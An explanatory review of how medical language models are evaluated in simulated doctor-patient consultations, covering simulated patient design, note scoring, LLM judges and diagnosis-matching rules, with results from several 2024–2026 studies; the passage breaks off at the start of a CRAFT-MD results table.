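# Evaluating medical language models on simulated doctor-patient consultations: diagnosis, note quality, readability and text overlap

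## What a simulated consultation is and what it produces

A simulated consultation is a test in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plays a doctor questioning a patient. A second language model plays the patient and answers from a written description of the illness. When the questioning ends, the model being tested gives a diagnosis and, in some versions, writes the note a doctor would leave in the patient's record. Researchers then score whether the diagnosis is right, how good the note is, how easy it is to read, and how closely its wording matches a clinician's note for the same case.

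The model being tested, called the *doctor model*, talks with a *simulated patient*. The simulated patient answers from a *case file*, a record of symptoms, history, test results and diagnosis that the doctor model cannot see.

### Why exam questions were not enough

For years researchers measured the medical ability of language models mostly with exam questions. A typical question describes a patient's symptoms, findings and laboratory values and offers a handful of possible answers. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) reports that models achieve near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research, likens judging clinical readiness by such exams to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules.

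The weakness lies in who selects the facts. Whoever wrote the question has already decided what matters and put it in the paragraph. A doctor starts with much less, and *MTDiag* (2026) stresses that the history has to come out of a conversation with someone who may be vague, forgetful or unaware of what is relevant. Zhi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue*, treat this mathematically, as a series of decisions by someone who cannot observe the true state of affairs. If the illness does not change during the visit, their formula reduces to Bayes' rule:

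$$b_t(s) \propto P(o_t \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

Here $b_t(s)$ is the probability that the doctor gives to condition $s$ after the latest answer $o_t$, and $P(o_t \mid s, a_{t-1})$ is the probability that a patient with $s$ would give that answer to the question $a_{t-1}$. An exam question supplies all the answers at once and tests only the final belief, while a consultation also tests the choice of questions.

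Models score lower when they have to ask for information. Results published in January 2025 for CRAFT-MD, an early conversational test, covered four models. According to Harvard Medical School, all four did well on exam-style questions and worse in conversation. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* found a similar drop with neurosurgery board questions. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, named the right diagnosis in 69% of cases when given the full information and in 35% when it had to ask.

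Newer models still lose accuracy. In *Hx2Dx* (November 2026), every model did worse in conversation than with the complete case. GPT Luna 6 ranked first with the complete case but third in conversation, behind GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Hx2Dx* defines *gathering loss* as the share of its accuracy that a model loses because it must collect the evidence itself. By that definition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 69% to 35% is a loss of about half. Some of the loss may have little to do with bad questions, since a complete case may contain a scan or laboratory result that gives the diagnosis away.

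### The exam with actors

Medical schools had the same problem with their students half a century ago. Clinical exams then consisted of one long case and several short ones, and a candidate's mark depended partly on which cases they happened to get. The objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, replaced this with a circuit of short stations, the same for every candidate, where examiners mark what they see against a checklist. Gleeson, who coined the name, gives a first-hand history in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* (2026). Ronald Harden and colleagues in Glasgow published a preliminary report in 1975. The first OSCE took place in Dundee in June 1977, with 20 stations and more than 100 final-year students in a single morning, and the name appeared in print in 1979.

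At many stations the candidate meets a *standardized patient*, an actor who has learned to present an illness in the same way each time. In France, these encounters last 7 to 10 minutes and an evaluator watches, according to *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026). *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in German-speaking countries, reports that good reliability requires more than 10 stations.

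The American version, a licensing exam called Step 2 Clinical Skills, comes closest to the current benchmarks. It had 12 encounters of 15 minutes each, and the licensing body dropped it after the pandemic. *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned 44 practice cases for the exam into a test for language models. According to the paper, in each encounter the student read a sheet on the door with the patient's complaint and vital signs, went through 30 to 40 rounds of questions, performed three to five examinations, explained the likely causes to the patient, and then wrote a note with three possible diagnoses.

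Yao and colleagues place the two kinds of exam on Miller's pyramid, a framework from medical education that ranks levels of clinical competence. Written questions test the levels "knows" and "knows how", while an OSCE tests the next level, "shows how". Neither tests the level above that, which is what a doctor does in practice. The best average in their benchmark was 62 out of 100, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at a time when leading models scored above 90 on written questions. These scores are only loosely comparable, because written exams count right answers and the benchmark mostly adds up points for quality.

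In 2024, *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic* proposed "Artificial Intelligence Structured Clinical Examinations". Some research groups kept the human actors. For *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Google ran a blinded remote OSCE with 159 scenarios, in which patient-actors consulted either its system AMIE or a primary care physician. A later study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, compared AMIE with 21 physicians on 100 scenarios, each with several visits. Actors are expensive, and most newer benchmarks use a language model instead, which makes larger evaluations possible. For *ClinDEF*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) generated five sets of 300 cases and tested 15 models on them.

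### One patient, from case file to scores

Ruth Adler is an invented patient, 52 years old, with chest pain. Her case file records a sharp pain on the right side since yesterday evening, worse when she breathes in, and breathlessness on the stairs. It mentions a ten-hour flight four days ago, a sore left calf that she blames on the cramped seat, hormone tablets for the menopause, and an allergy to penicillin. It also lists a pulse of 108, an oxygen saturation of 92%, a heart tracing (ECG) that shows only a fast heartbeat, and a CT scan that shows a clot in an artery of the lung. The last entry is pulmonary embolism, the *reference diagnosis*, which the benchmark treats as correct.

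Benchmark builders get such files from several places. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the hospital records of 437 real patients. *AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) converted ordinary exam questions. Where a question left out background such as smoking habits, a language model filled in something plausible, but it never made up missing test results. Tang and colleagues generated new cases from a map of diseases and their symptoms, to avoid cases that a model might have memorised in training. The file is the standard for most of what follows, though the doctor model gets no score for the file itself.

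In ClinDEF the simulated patient speaks first, so the consultation opens with Adler saying that her chest has hurt since last night. In AutoMedic the doctor model speaks first, knowing only basic data such as her age and sex. Neither ClinDEF nor AutoMedic scores this first line separately.

At each turn in ClinDEF, the doctor model can do one of three things: ask the patient a question, order a test, or state a diagnosis. Suppose it asks what the pain feels like, what makes it worse, and whether Adler has travelled recently. She mentions the flight. When it asks about her legs, she mentions the sore calf. The doctor model then takes her vital signs and orders an ECG and a CT scan, and a third program, which plays the examiner, returns the results. The doctor model never asks about medicines or allergies, so the hormone tablets and penicillin allergy in her file never come up. The simulated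 patient is usually instructed not to volunteer or invent much. *Beyond the Individual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, instructs it to stay strictly within the case text and to answer "I'm not sure" or something similar when the text doesn't contain the answer. Simulated patients do not always follow these instructions.

This stage produces a transcript. Researchers score it by counting items such as the turns used and the relevant findings per case, or by grading the doctor model's conduct. The two kinds of score can differ sharply. In the tests that Niu and colleagues published in June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 4.99 out of 5 for questioning skill but failed to cover the past medical history in about 93% of consultations.

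A simulated consultation needs a rule for when to stop. ClinDEF stops when the doctor model states a diagnosis or after 15 turns, and running out of turns counts as a failure. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* reports that AgentClinic, an OSCE-style benchmark by Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026), allows the doctor model up to 20 turns, after which it must commit to a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues' system stops asking questions once it has filled every required field of the note or the patient has said that the information is unavailable. Models also differ in when they stop by themselves. In the same study, GPT-4o averaged 4.6 turns and Gemini 2.5 almost 30. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), accuracy barely improved beyond a short interview because most models spent the extra turns on more questions of the same low value, although HuatuoGPT,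 a specialised medical model, was an exception.

The next output is the diagnosis, usually a short piece of free text. Its metric is *diagnostic accuracy*, the share of cases in which the answer matches the reference diagnosis. Adler's doctor model writes "acute PE" and the file has "pulmonary embolism", so a person or a program must decide that these are the same. In ClinDEF (December 2025), accuracy ranged from 48% for Qwen2.5-7B to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

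The doctor model then writes its note. The common format is the *SOAP note*, which grew out of the physician Lawrence Weed's work on organising records around a patient's problems. Its four parts keep the evidence apart from the interpretation. Adler's might look like this:

| Part | What belongs there | The doctor model's note |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | What the patient reports | Sharp right-sided chest pain since yesterday, worse on breathing in. Breathless on stairs. Ten-hour flight four days ago. No family history of clots. |
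| Objective | Examination findings and test results | Pulse 108, oxygen saturation 92%. ECG: fast, otherwise normal. CT: clot in a lung artery. |
| Assessment | Diagnosis, reasoning and alternatives | Pulmonary embolism after a long flight. Heart attack less likely. |
| Plan | Further tests, treatment and follow-up | Start a blood thinner. Admit for observation. |

The diagnosis is right, but the note has faults. Adler mentioned her sore calf and the note leaves it out, which is an *omission*. Nobody asked about her family, so the line about clots is an *unsupported statement*, often called a hallucination. The hormone tablets are also missing, but only because they never came up. Diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure any of these problems, so researchers score the note separately.

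One way to score a note is with a *rubric*, a list of items with written criteria and points. An item for Adler's note might give up to four points for saying where the pain is, how bad it is, when it started, and what makes it worse. Rubrics can also score dialogues. ClinDEF's rubric divides 100 points among seven items, with 30 for a correct diagnosis and 10 for acknowledging uncertainty.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that marks a note or transcript against the rubric, which makes it practical to grade thousands of texts. Its reliability depends heavily on the model used. Yao and colleagues compared several judges with medical experts. GPT-4's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.90 for the questions put to the patient but only 0.47 for the closing talk. GPT-3.5's correlation on the questions was −0.25, meaning it tended to give higher marks where the experts gave lower ones. Both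 models are now old, but it is still worth checking whether a study that relies on an LLM judge has compared its marks with experts'.

A *reference note* is a note on the same case that a clinician wrote or that experts curated. Overlap metrics such as chrF++ measure how many short character sequences and words the two notes share. A reference note from a real patient's record can contain facts that never came up in the simulated consultation. Adler's would list the hormone tablets and the penicillin allergy, so the doctor model's note would score lower on overlap because the model didn't ask about them, however well it wrote up the rest. Readability scores come either from a formula that counts things like sentence length and syllables or from a rubric on how well the note is organised. Chen and colleagues combine rubrics for reasoning, format and readability with chrF++.

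### Consulting, writing up and answering questions

Two other tests are easy to confuse with simulated consultations because they use much the same metrics. In one, the model receives the finished transcript of a visit and writes the note. In the other, a patient types a question and the model writes a reply. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* puts clinical decisions, note generation and patient communication in separate categories. Niu and colleagues argue that readiness for use should be judged for specific parts of the workflow rather than for a model as a whole.

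A model that writes a note from a transcript already has every available fact. It can omit things or make them up, but it doesn't have to ask questions, so even an excellent score doesn't show whether it would have asked about Adler's legs. A thin note at the end of a simulated consultation is also hard to interpret, because it may come from a poor interview, poor writing or both, and the note's score alone cannot separate them. One way to remove the effect of the interview is to give every model the same transcripts. *Hx2Dx* did this for one of its comparisons, using transcripts from GLM 5.3 Flash's consultations and comparing only the diagnoses. Few benchmarks that score notes seem to include a control of this kind.

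Answering written questions is even further from a simulated consultation. The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and scoring rubrics written by physicians. Many of the conversations have several turns, but Oh and colleagues point out that models in such tests respond to a fixed history and do not steer the exchange. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), which has a simulated patient, treats HealthBench as a complement to its own test for much the same reason.

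Good behaviour also differs between answering a patient's question and conducting a consultation. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (October 2026) used a prompt that limited the model to giving health information, because unconstrained models strayed into managing the patient's treatment. A doctor model under that restriction would decline to diagnose Ruth Adler, and a consultation benchmark would mark it wrong. The reply is also written for a layperson and the SOAP note for another clinician, so a term like "pulmonary embolism" may need explaining in the reply but be appropriate in the note.

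## The simulated patient and how it changes the scores

A doctor model has only the information the simulated patient gives it. If the patient recites the whole history in the first answer, the model doesn't have to ask for it, and the consultation becomes much like a written exam question. A patient that invents symptoms or history can lead the model to the wrong diagnosis even when the interview is good. A benchmark's accuracy figure therefore depends partly on how its builders designed the patient.

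### Building the patient

The simplest simulated patient is a general-purpose language model whose instructions contain the case file and a few rules. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt, adapted from an earlier benchmark. The prompt tells the model that it is a patient without medical knowledge, that it must stay in character, use lay terms and keep its messages short, and that it "will be penalized" if it generates new symptoms.

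Giving the simulated patient the whole case file is risky because the file usually contains the diagnosis. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) splits each case into the patient's opening message, a private list of facts for the patient, and material that only the graders see. The reference diagnosis goes to the graders unless the patient already knows it according to the source. In Ruth Adler's case, the chest pain would go into the opening message, and the flight, the sore calf and the hormone tablets into the private list. Her CT result would have to stay out of both because it nearly gives away the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism.

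Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*, found that the patient's information in their set of 50 hospital cases contained the diagnosis. GPT-4 chose the right diagnosis in 64% of those cases, compared with 53% in a set of exam cases where it had to work the diagnosis out. The two sets differ in other ways, so the presence of the diagnosis may explain only part of the gap.

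Case files also tend to use doctors' language, which a simulated patient easily copies. In a transcript from Liao and colleagues, the doctor model recommends a scan of a patient's ear, and the patient replies with MRI findings about soft tissue in the cartilaginous part of the ear canal. A real patient might read that from a report but would be unlikely to say it unprompted. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) avoids this by having a language model rewrite each case as 8 to 16 facts in everyday words.

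The next choice is what the patient may volunteer. *3MDBench* (Sviridov, Miftakhova and colleagues, 2025) gives the doctor model one basic complaint and a photograph at the start, and the patient reveals further complaints only during the conversation. Luo and colleagues similarly have the patient mention only the main complaint in the first turn.

Builders also have to decide what the patient says when asked about something that isn't in the file. Liao and colleagues' patient answers no, while Chen and colleagues' patient says something like "I'm not sure". Adler's file, for example, contains nothing about clots in her family. If the patient says no, a gap in the file becomes a medical finding. The doctor model can then write "no family history of clots" in its note, and the transcript will support it.

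Simulated consultations need a separate rule for test results. Liao and colleagues' patient has the results and reports them when the doctor model recommends the right test, whereas ClinDEF gives them to a separate examiner. Luo and colleagues leave examinations and laboratory tests out of the patient's facts altogether, but this didn't fully keep results out of the consultations. In one consultation about vertigo, Qwen 3.5 Plus carried out a test that involves moving the patient's head, and the vertigo returned. The patient model presumably made up that result, which happened to be correct.

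### Keeping the patient to the facts

Telling a model not to invent things doesn't stop it from doing so. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with a simulated patient, played by Llama 3.1 70B, that never sees the diagnosis. Without a checker, the patient invented symptoms in 24.2% of responses. A checker that relied on a prompt alone reduced this to 17.8%.

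Their full system reduced it to 6.7%. After the patient model drafts an answer, a checker splits the draft into separate medical claims. The system then looks up the five closest entries for each claim in a large medical vocabulary, where entries from this patient's record are tagged. If the record supports "I take my blood pressure pill", the answer passes. If the patient says "I take my diabetes pill" but has no diabetes, the answer goes back for rewriting, at most twice. Realism fell only slightly, from an average rating of 4.18 out of 5 for the unchecked patient to 4.05. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may invent less without a checker.

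The choice of patient model also matters. Sviridov and colleagues compared six candidates on factuality, which they define as the share of a patient's utterances that refer to a symptom in its prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.98 and Falcon-7B 0.59, although Falcon's replies were the most relevant to the doctor's questions. The measure is a weak check for invented symptoms, because an utterance with one real and one invented symptom would still count as factual.

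Another way to control the simulated patient is to classify each of the doctor model's turns and choose the reply by type. Liao and colleagues' system uses ten types. If the patient's file can answer a question, the patient gives the matching information. If the question is too broad, the patient asks the doctor model to be more specific. This last rule is debatable, because doctors often begin with a deliberately broad question, and a real patient would just start talking.

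*Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer list of 31 topics, such as when a symptom started or what makes it worse. Its system, EasyMED, identifies the topic of a question, fetches the matching fact from the record, and then writes a reply. "When did this begin?" and "How long have you had it?" should therefore retrieve the same fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which identifies the topics, classified 96.3% of test questions correctly. Medical students had removed the ambiguous questions from that test, so questions from a doctor model that asks several things at once may be harder to classify.

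### Patients who are hard to interview

A patient that keeps to the facts can still be much easier to interview than a real one. *PatientSim* (2025) varies the patient's personality, language proficiency, memory of the medical history and degree of confusion, all through the prompt. Mansouri and colleagues object that a model with instructions to be forgetful may invent a timeline that contradicts the record. That is why they pair their checker with six adjustable kinds of "noise":

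- poor memory
- limited health literacy
- emotional distress
- a rambling style
- reluctance to disclose something stigmatised, such as drinking
- fixed ideas from reading about symptoms online

Each noisy patient got two of these, at mild to fairly severe levels. Seven open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 then interviewed 300 patients, whose cases came from a synthetic dataset and from emergency department records. The table gives each model's diagnostic accuracy with cooperative and noisy patients.

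| Doctor model | Cooperative patient | Noisy patient | Fall, in points | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 | 35.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 | 36.0% |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 | 35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 | 48.8% |
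| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 | 55.1% |

The noise lowered the small models' scores most, and extra medical training did little to reduce the drop. The seven models rank in the same order in both columns, so a benchmark with cooperative patients would have ranked them correctly but overstated how well each would do with difficult patients.

In 43.6% of the failures, a passing remark by the patient misled the model. In one example, a patient with pneumonia rambles about a family trip, and the model starts looking for travel infections. Another 38.2% occurred because the model never clarified everyday terms such as "sugar problems". In the rest, the model settled on a diagnosis too early.

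How far accuracy falls depends on how much noise the experimenters add. One kind of noise lowered accuracy by 9.7 points. When Mansouri and colleagues raised both kinds of noise from none to fairly severe, the simulated patient's faithfulness to the record also fell, from 99.6% to 93.3%. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from wrong facts rather than the muddled ones the experiment was meant to test.

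### Which behaviour does the damage

Luo and colleagues separate the behaviours more cleanly, and with newer models. They scripted five aspects of a patient's behaviour, each at a moderate and an extreme level, and made the patient cooperate in every other respect. These ten scripts, a cooperative baseline and six pairs of extreme behaviours make 17 configurations. Five doctor models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2) ran all of them on 85 cases, for 7,225 dialogues.

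With a cooperative patient, accuracy ranged from 69.4% for Qwen to 90.6% for Gemini and averaged 78.8%. The next table shows how much that average changed.

| What changes | Moderate level | Change, in points | Extreme level | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Vague | +0.7 | Incoherent | +2.4 |
| Attitude | Impatient | −6.6 | Dominant | −8.2 |
| Disclosure | Reluctant | −2.8 | Withholding | −9.9 |
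| Understanding of the illness | Partial | −5.9 | Complete denial | −10.3 |
| Consistency | Occasional contradiction | −3.1 | Fabricating symptoms | −22.4 |

Fabrication was the only behaviour that had a statistically significant effect on all five models. Gemini dropped from 90.6% to 60.0% and lost its lead to GPT-5.4, which dropped from 82.4% to 63.5%.

Luo and colleagues explain the pattern by looking at how many of the patient's key facts came out in the conversation. Fabricating patients still revealed most of them, only about 6 percentage points fewer, but their false symptoms misled the models. Withholding and dominant patients revealed about 8 points fewer but harmed the models' performance less. A doctor can recover a hidden fact through persistent questioning, but ruling out a false one requires something to check the story against, such as an examination or a laboratory result,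 and this benchmark includes neither.

Fabrication also makes other difficult behaviour worse. If two behaviours did their damage independently, the accuracy with both would be the product of the two separate accuracies divided by the baseline. Luo and colleagues compare this expectation with the observed result:

$$\text{O/E} = \frac{A_{\text{both}} \times A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_1 \times A_2}$$

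$A_1$ and $A_2$ are the accuracies with each behaviour alone, and a ratio below 1 means that the pair lowers accuracy more than expected. Average accuracy was 56.5% with fabrication alone and 68.9% with withholding alone, so the expected accuracy with both was 49.4%. The actual accuracy was 40.2%, a ratio of 0.81. The three pairs that included fabrication had ratios between 0.70 and 0.81, while the other three had ratios close to 1.

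In the vertigo case, for example, the patient had a harmless inner-ear condition that causes short attacks of vertigo when the head moves. All five models diagnosed it when the patient only fabricated information and when the patient only withheld it. When the patient did both, exaggerating how long the attack lasted and withholding the facts that would have corrected that impression, four models diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Qwen still diagnosed the inner-ear condition because it asked whether the attack had started with a change of head position.

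Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60 to 81% of patients report withholding relevant information from clinicians, so such patients are not unusual. For exaggeration and fabrication, they cite rates of 15 to 50% of clinical assessments, depending on the context. That range is too wide for readers to judge how much weight the 22-point fall deserves.

Their results seem to conflict with those of Mansouri and colleagues, who found that rambling and vague everyday terms caused most of the failures. Newer models may explain part of the difference, since those in *MedDialBench* are one to three years more recent. The patients also differ. Luo and colleagues' incoherent patient talks a lot and reveals slightly more facts than the cooperative one, so the doctor model gets a less clear account but doesn't miss any information. We can't tell from these studies which explanation matters more,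 because they have no doctor model in common.

The model that plays the patient can also change the result. Luo and colleagues tested four candidates on two pilot cases and counted how many of nine scripted behaviours each carried out. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine, so they used it as the patient. GPT-5.1 carried out two and otherwise acted like a slightly reserved but helpful patient. If GPT-5.1 had played the patient, the doctor models would probably have looked much more robust than they were.

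### The cases that dropped out

Luo and colleagues selected the 85 cases from 107 OSCE cases in AgentClinic. Each of the five doctor models held one consultation per case with a cooperative patient, and a case was kept if at least one model got the diagnosis right. They say that the other 22 cases required an examination or a scan. The filter makes sense for a study of difficult patients, since a difficult patient can't lower accuracy on a case that no model can solve.

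Removing the 22 cases that all five models failed does inflate the baseline scores, though. Gemini's 90.6% is 77 cases out of 85. If the same run filtered the cases and produced the baseline scores, Gemini solved 77 of 107, or 72%, and Qwen's 69% becomes 55%. The ranking stays the same because all five models failed the same cases, but a newer model that could solve some of them would get no credit.

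Reusing the run would also make the falls in accuracy look slightly larger than they are. Some cases would have passed the filter on a lucky guess, and that luck would raise the baseline but not carry over to the difficult patients. The effect is probably small, since accuracy with vague and incoherent patients was no lower than the baseline.

### Simulated users and real ones

Mansouri, Luo and their colleagues chose their patients' difficulties themselves. Bean and colleagues at Oxford had members of the public use chatbots, then repeated the experiment with simulated users.

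Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of the kind people face at home, such as a sudden severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK took part. Each worked through one or two scenarios using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use at home. They then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind.

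When the chatbots got the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a relevant condition, for which the control group's odds were 1.76 times as high.

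Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message gave only partial information in 16 of them. Users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but many users left it out of their final answer.

In the simulated version, GPT-4o played the user ten times for each combination of scenario and chatbot, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real people. Their results also varied much less than those of real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did.

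The simulation was too optimistic, and it also barely showed which scenarios were hard for real users. For each chatbot, Bean and colleagues fitted a line that predicts real users' accuracy on a scenario from simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation corresponds to a 10-point difference among real users. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action. For identifying conditions they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation had no predictive value. The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, but even their upper ends are well below 1.

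The Oxford study is the best evidence against assuming that simulated patients can stand in for real people, though it doesn't transfer directly to consultation benchmarks. Its users led the conversation and gave the final answer, whereas in a consultation benchmark the doctor model asks the questions and names the diagnosis. The participants were also acting out a scenario and were not ill. All three chatbots date from 2024 or earlier, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would help real users more or only widen the gap. The simulated users also had a basic prompt, without the confusion or reluctance that later simulators add.

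More realistic simulators now exist. *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,053 real conversations between patients and chatbots and presents a simulator that controls clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and style separately. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. When four language models assessed the urgency of 1,164 cases, the patient's style of communication could significantly change the result. *SIM-UT* (2026) is also based on real conversations, from three health chatbots. Local experts corrected its simulated users, including those who mix Hindi and English, until they sounded right.

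Making a simulated patient sound real to a reader is easier than passing the test Bean and colleagues set, because a patient that sounds real can still be wrong about which cases real people will find difficult. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the Oxford comparison with one of the newer simulators.

### Why researchers simulate anyway

With a simulated patient, researchers can change one behaviour, hold the clinical facts fixed and measure the effect on the score. No group of actors could play 85 patients in 17 ways for five doctor models and keep everything else the same. Researchers can also find out whether a model gives dangerous advice without exposing a real patient to it. Simulation is also cheaper than hiring actors. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a training session at about $0.73 with EasyMED and about $53 with a human actor.

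Simulated patients agree fairly well with people playing patients in studies that have compared the two. Liao and colleagues found that their question-sorting patient behaved more like human role-players than other simulators did, and that its scores were steadier than the humans' as the conversation went on. Zhang and colleagues built SPBench, a benchmark for such comparisons, which has 58 cases and puts the same recorded questions to every simulated patient. GPT-4o then scores the answers on eight criteria, including consistency with the case, revealing only what the doctor asked for, and avoiding medical jargon.

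Human actors scored 97.3 out of 100 on SPBench, and EasyMED scored 97.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary instructions scored 95.0, GPT-4o 89.5 and the small Qwen3-8B 81.1. GPT-4o scored lowest on understanding the question, with 75.9 compared with 95.7 for the actors. The actors' answers come from published training manuals and may be tidier than live performances.

Actors are also an undemanding standard in one respect, because medical schools train them to be consistent and to answer what the student asks, which many real patients don't do. A simulated patient that matches an actor can reasonably replace one in an OSCE, but it may not resemble the people who would use a medical chatbot.

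Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MedRealMM*, avoid simulated patients for this reason. They took 5,620 consultations from a Chinese online hospital, cut each one off just before a reply that required clinical judgement, and asked models to write that reply. The patients' words and photographs are real, but the model writes only one reply, so the test cannot show how patients would have answered its questions.

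## Scoring the diagnosis and the treatment

Whether a free-text diagnosis counts as correct can depend on the matching rule, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing that rule.

### When two diagnoses count as the same

Another invented patient is a 60-year-old man with crushing chest pain. His reference diagnosis is "inferior ST-elevation myocardial infarction", which doctors shorten to "inferior STEMI". A myocardial infarction is a heart attack, and "inferior" refers to the lower wall of the heart. ST elevation is a pattern on the ECG which usually means that a coronary artery is completely blocked and that doctors must reopen it urgently.

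Suppose three doctor models interview this man and diagnose "heart attack", "acute coronary syndrome" and "inferior STEMI" respectively. Acute coronary syndrome is the broadest term because it also covers unstable angina, in which the heart muscle is short of blood but has not died.

*Exact match* compares the wording. All three answers fail, even "inferior STEMI", because the case file gives the full name. Exact match is only practical when the model picks from a fixed list of options.

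A more forgiving method is to define a set of acceptable diagnoses for each case. Niu and colleagues do this in AIPatient Arena, and their formula for accuracy is:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I\big(\hat{y}_i \in \mathcal{M}(y_i)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of cases, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's diagnosis for case $i$, and $\mathcal{M}(y_i)$ is the set of diagnoses that count as equivalent to the reference diagnosis $y_i$. The function $I$ equals 1 if the model's diagnosis is in the set and 0 otherwise. The set includes exact matches and valid partial matches, which differ in wording or subtype but represent the same clinical concept. Deciding which diagnoses represent the same concept is the difficult part of the scoring.

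Evaluators who use disease codes make that decision in advance, by choosing how much of the code must match. In the World Health Organization's ICD-10 classification, an inferior STEMI has the code I21.1, an unspecified heart attack I21.9, and an unspecified acute coronary syndrome I24.9. If the full code must match, only "inferior STEMI" is right. If the first three characters are enough, "heart attack" is right too. If any code from I20 to I25 is accepted, all three answers are right, but so is chronic heart disease that needs no emergency treatment.

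Many newer benchmarks use an LLM judge, which can grade a diagnosis instead of only marking it right or wrong. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) use OpenAI's o3 to score each diagnosis from 1 to 5 by criteria that physicians wrote. A 5 means the answer is clinically identical to the reference diagnosis or more specific. A 4 means the core disease is right and the missing detail would leave the patient's management largely unchanged. A 3 means the general category is right but the error would change the tests or the prognosis. Answers that score 4 or 5 count as correct.

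The table shows the results for the three answers. Those in the last two rows come from applying the published criteria by hand, and an LLM judge might decide differently.

| Rule | "Heart attack" | "Acute coronary syndrome" | "Inferior STEMI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Full ICD-10 code | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| First three characters of the code | Right | Wrong | Right |
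| AIPatient Arena's acceptable set | Right (partial match) | Wrong (incomplete) | Right |
| Microsoft's scale, cut-off at 4 | 3 or 4, so it could go either way | 3, wrong | 5, right |

"Heart attack" is a borderline answer on Microsoft's scale. It omits ST elevation, which determines how urgently doctors reopen the artery, so a strict judge would give it a 3. A judge who assumes that doctors at any hospital would see the ECG anyway might give it a 4.

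With *top-k accuracy*, the model gives a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and the case counts as correct if an acceptable one is among the first $k$. Nori and colleagues note that this method was used in earlier work with cases from the same medical journal, including a study of Google's AMIE that asked for ten diagnoses.

Suppose the correct diagnosis is inferior STEMI, and a model ranks "acute coronary syndrome" first, "heart attack" second and "inferior STEMI" third. If the full code must match, the model is wrong by top-1 accuracy and right by top-3, although its list gives the same diagnosis at three levels of detail. Top-$k$ accuracy suits a tool that reminds doctors of possibilities, but it is a weaker test of a model that has to choose the treatment itself. A model's top-$k$ score can't fall as $k$ rises, so comparing one model's top-10 score with another's top-1 is unfair.

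### CRAFT-MD and the help that answer options give

CRAFT-MD, the early conversational test, shows the size of these effects most clearly. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 2,000 cases from 12 specialties. Most were exam questions, and 100 were new skin cases that the researchers kept private. Each model diagnosed the cases from the written description, from a conversation with a simulated patient, and from the patient's opening description without follow-up questions. It did each version both with four answer options and without any.

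| Doctor model | Four options: written | Conversation | No follow-up | No options: written | Conversation | No follow-up |
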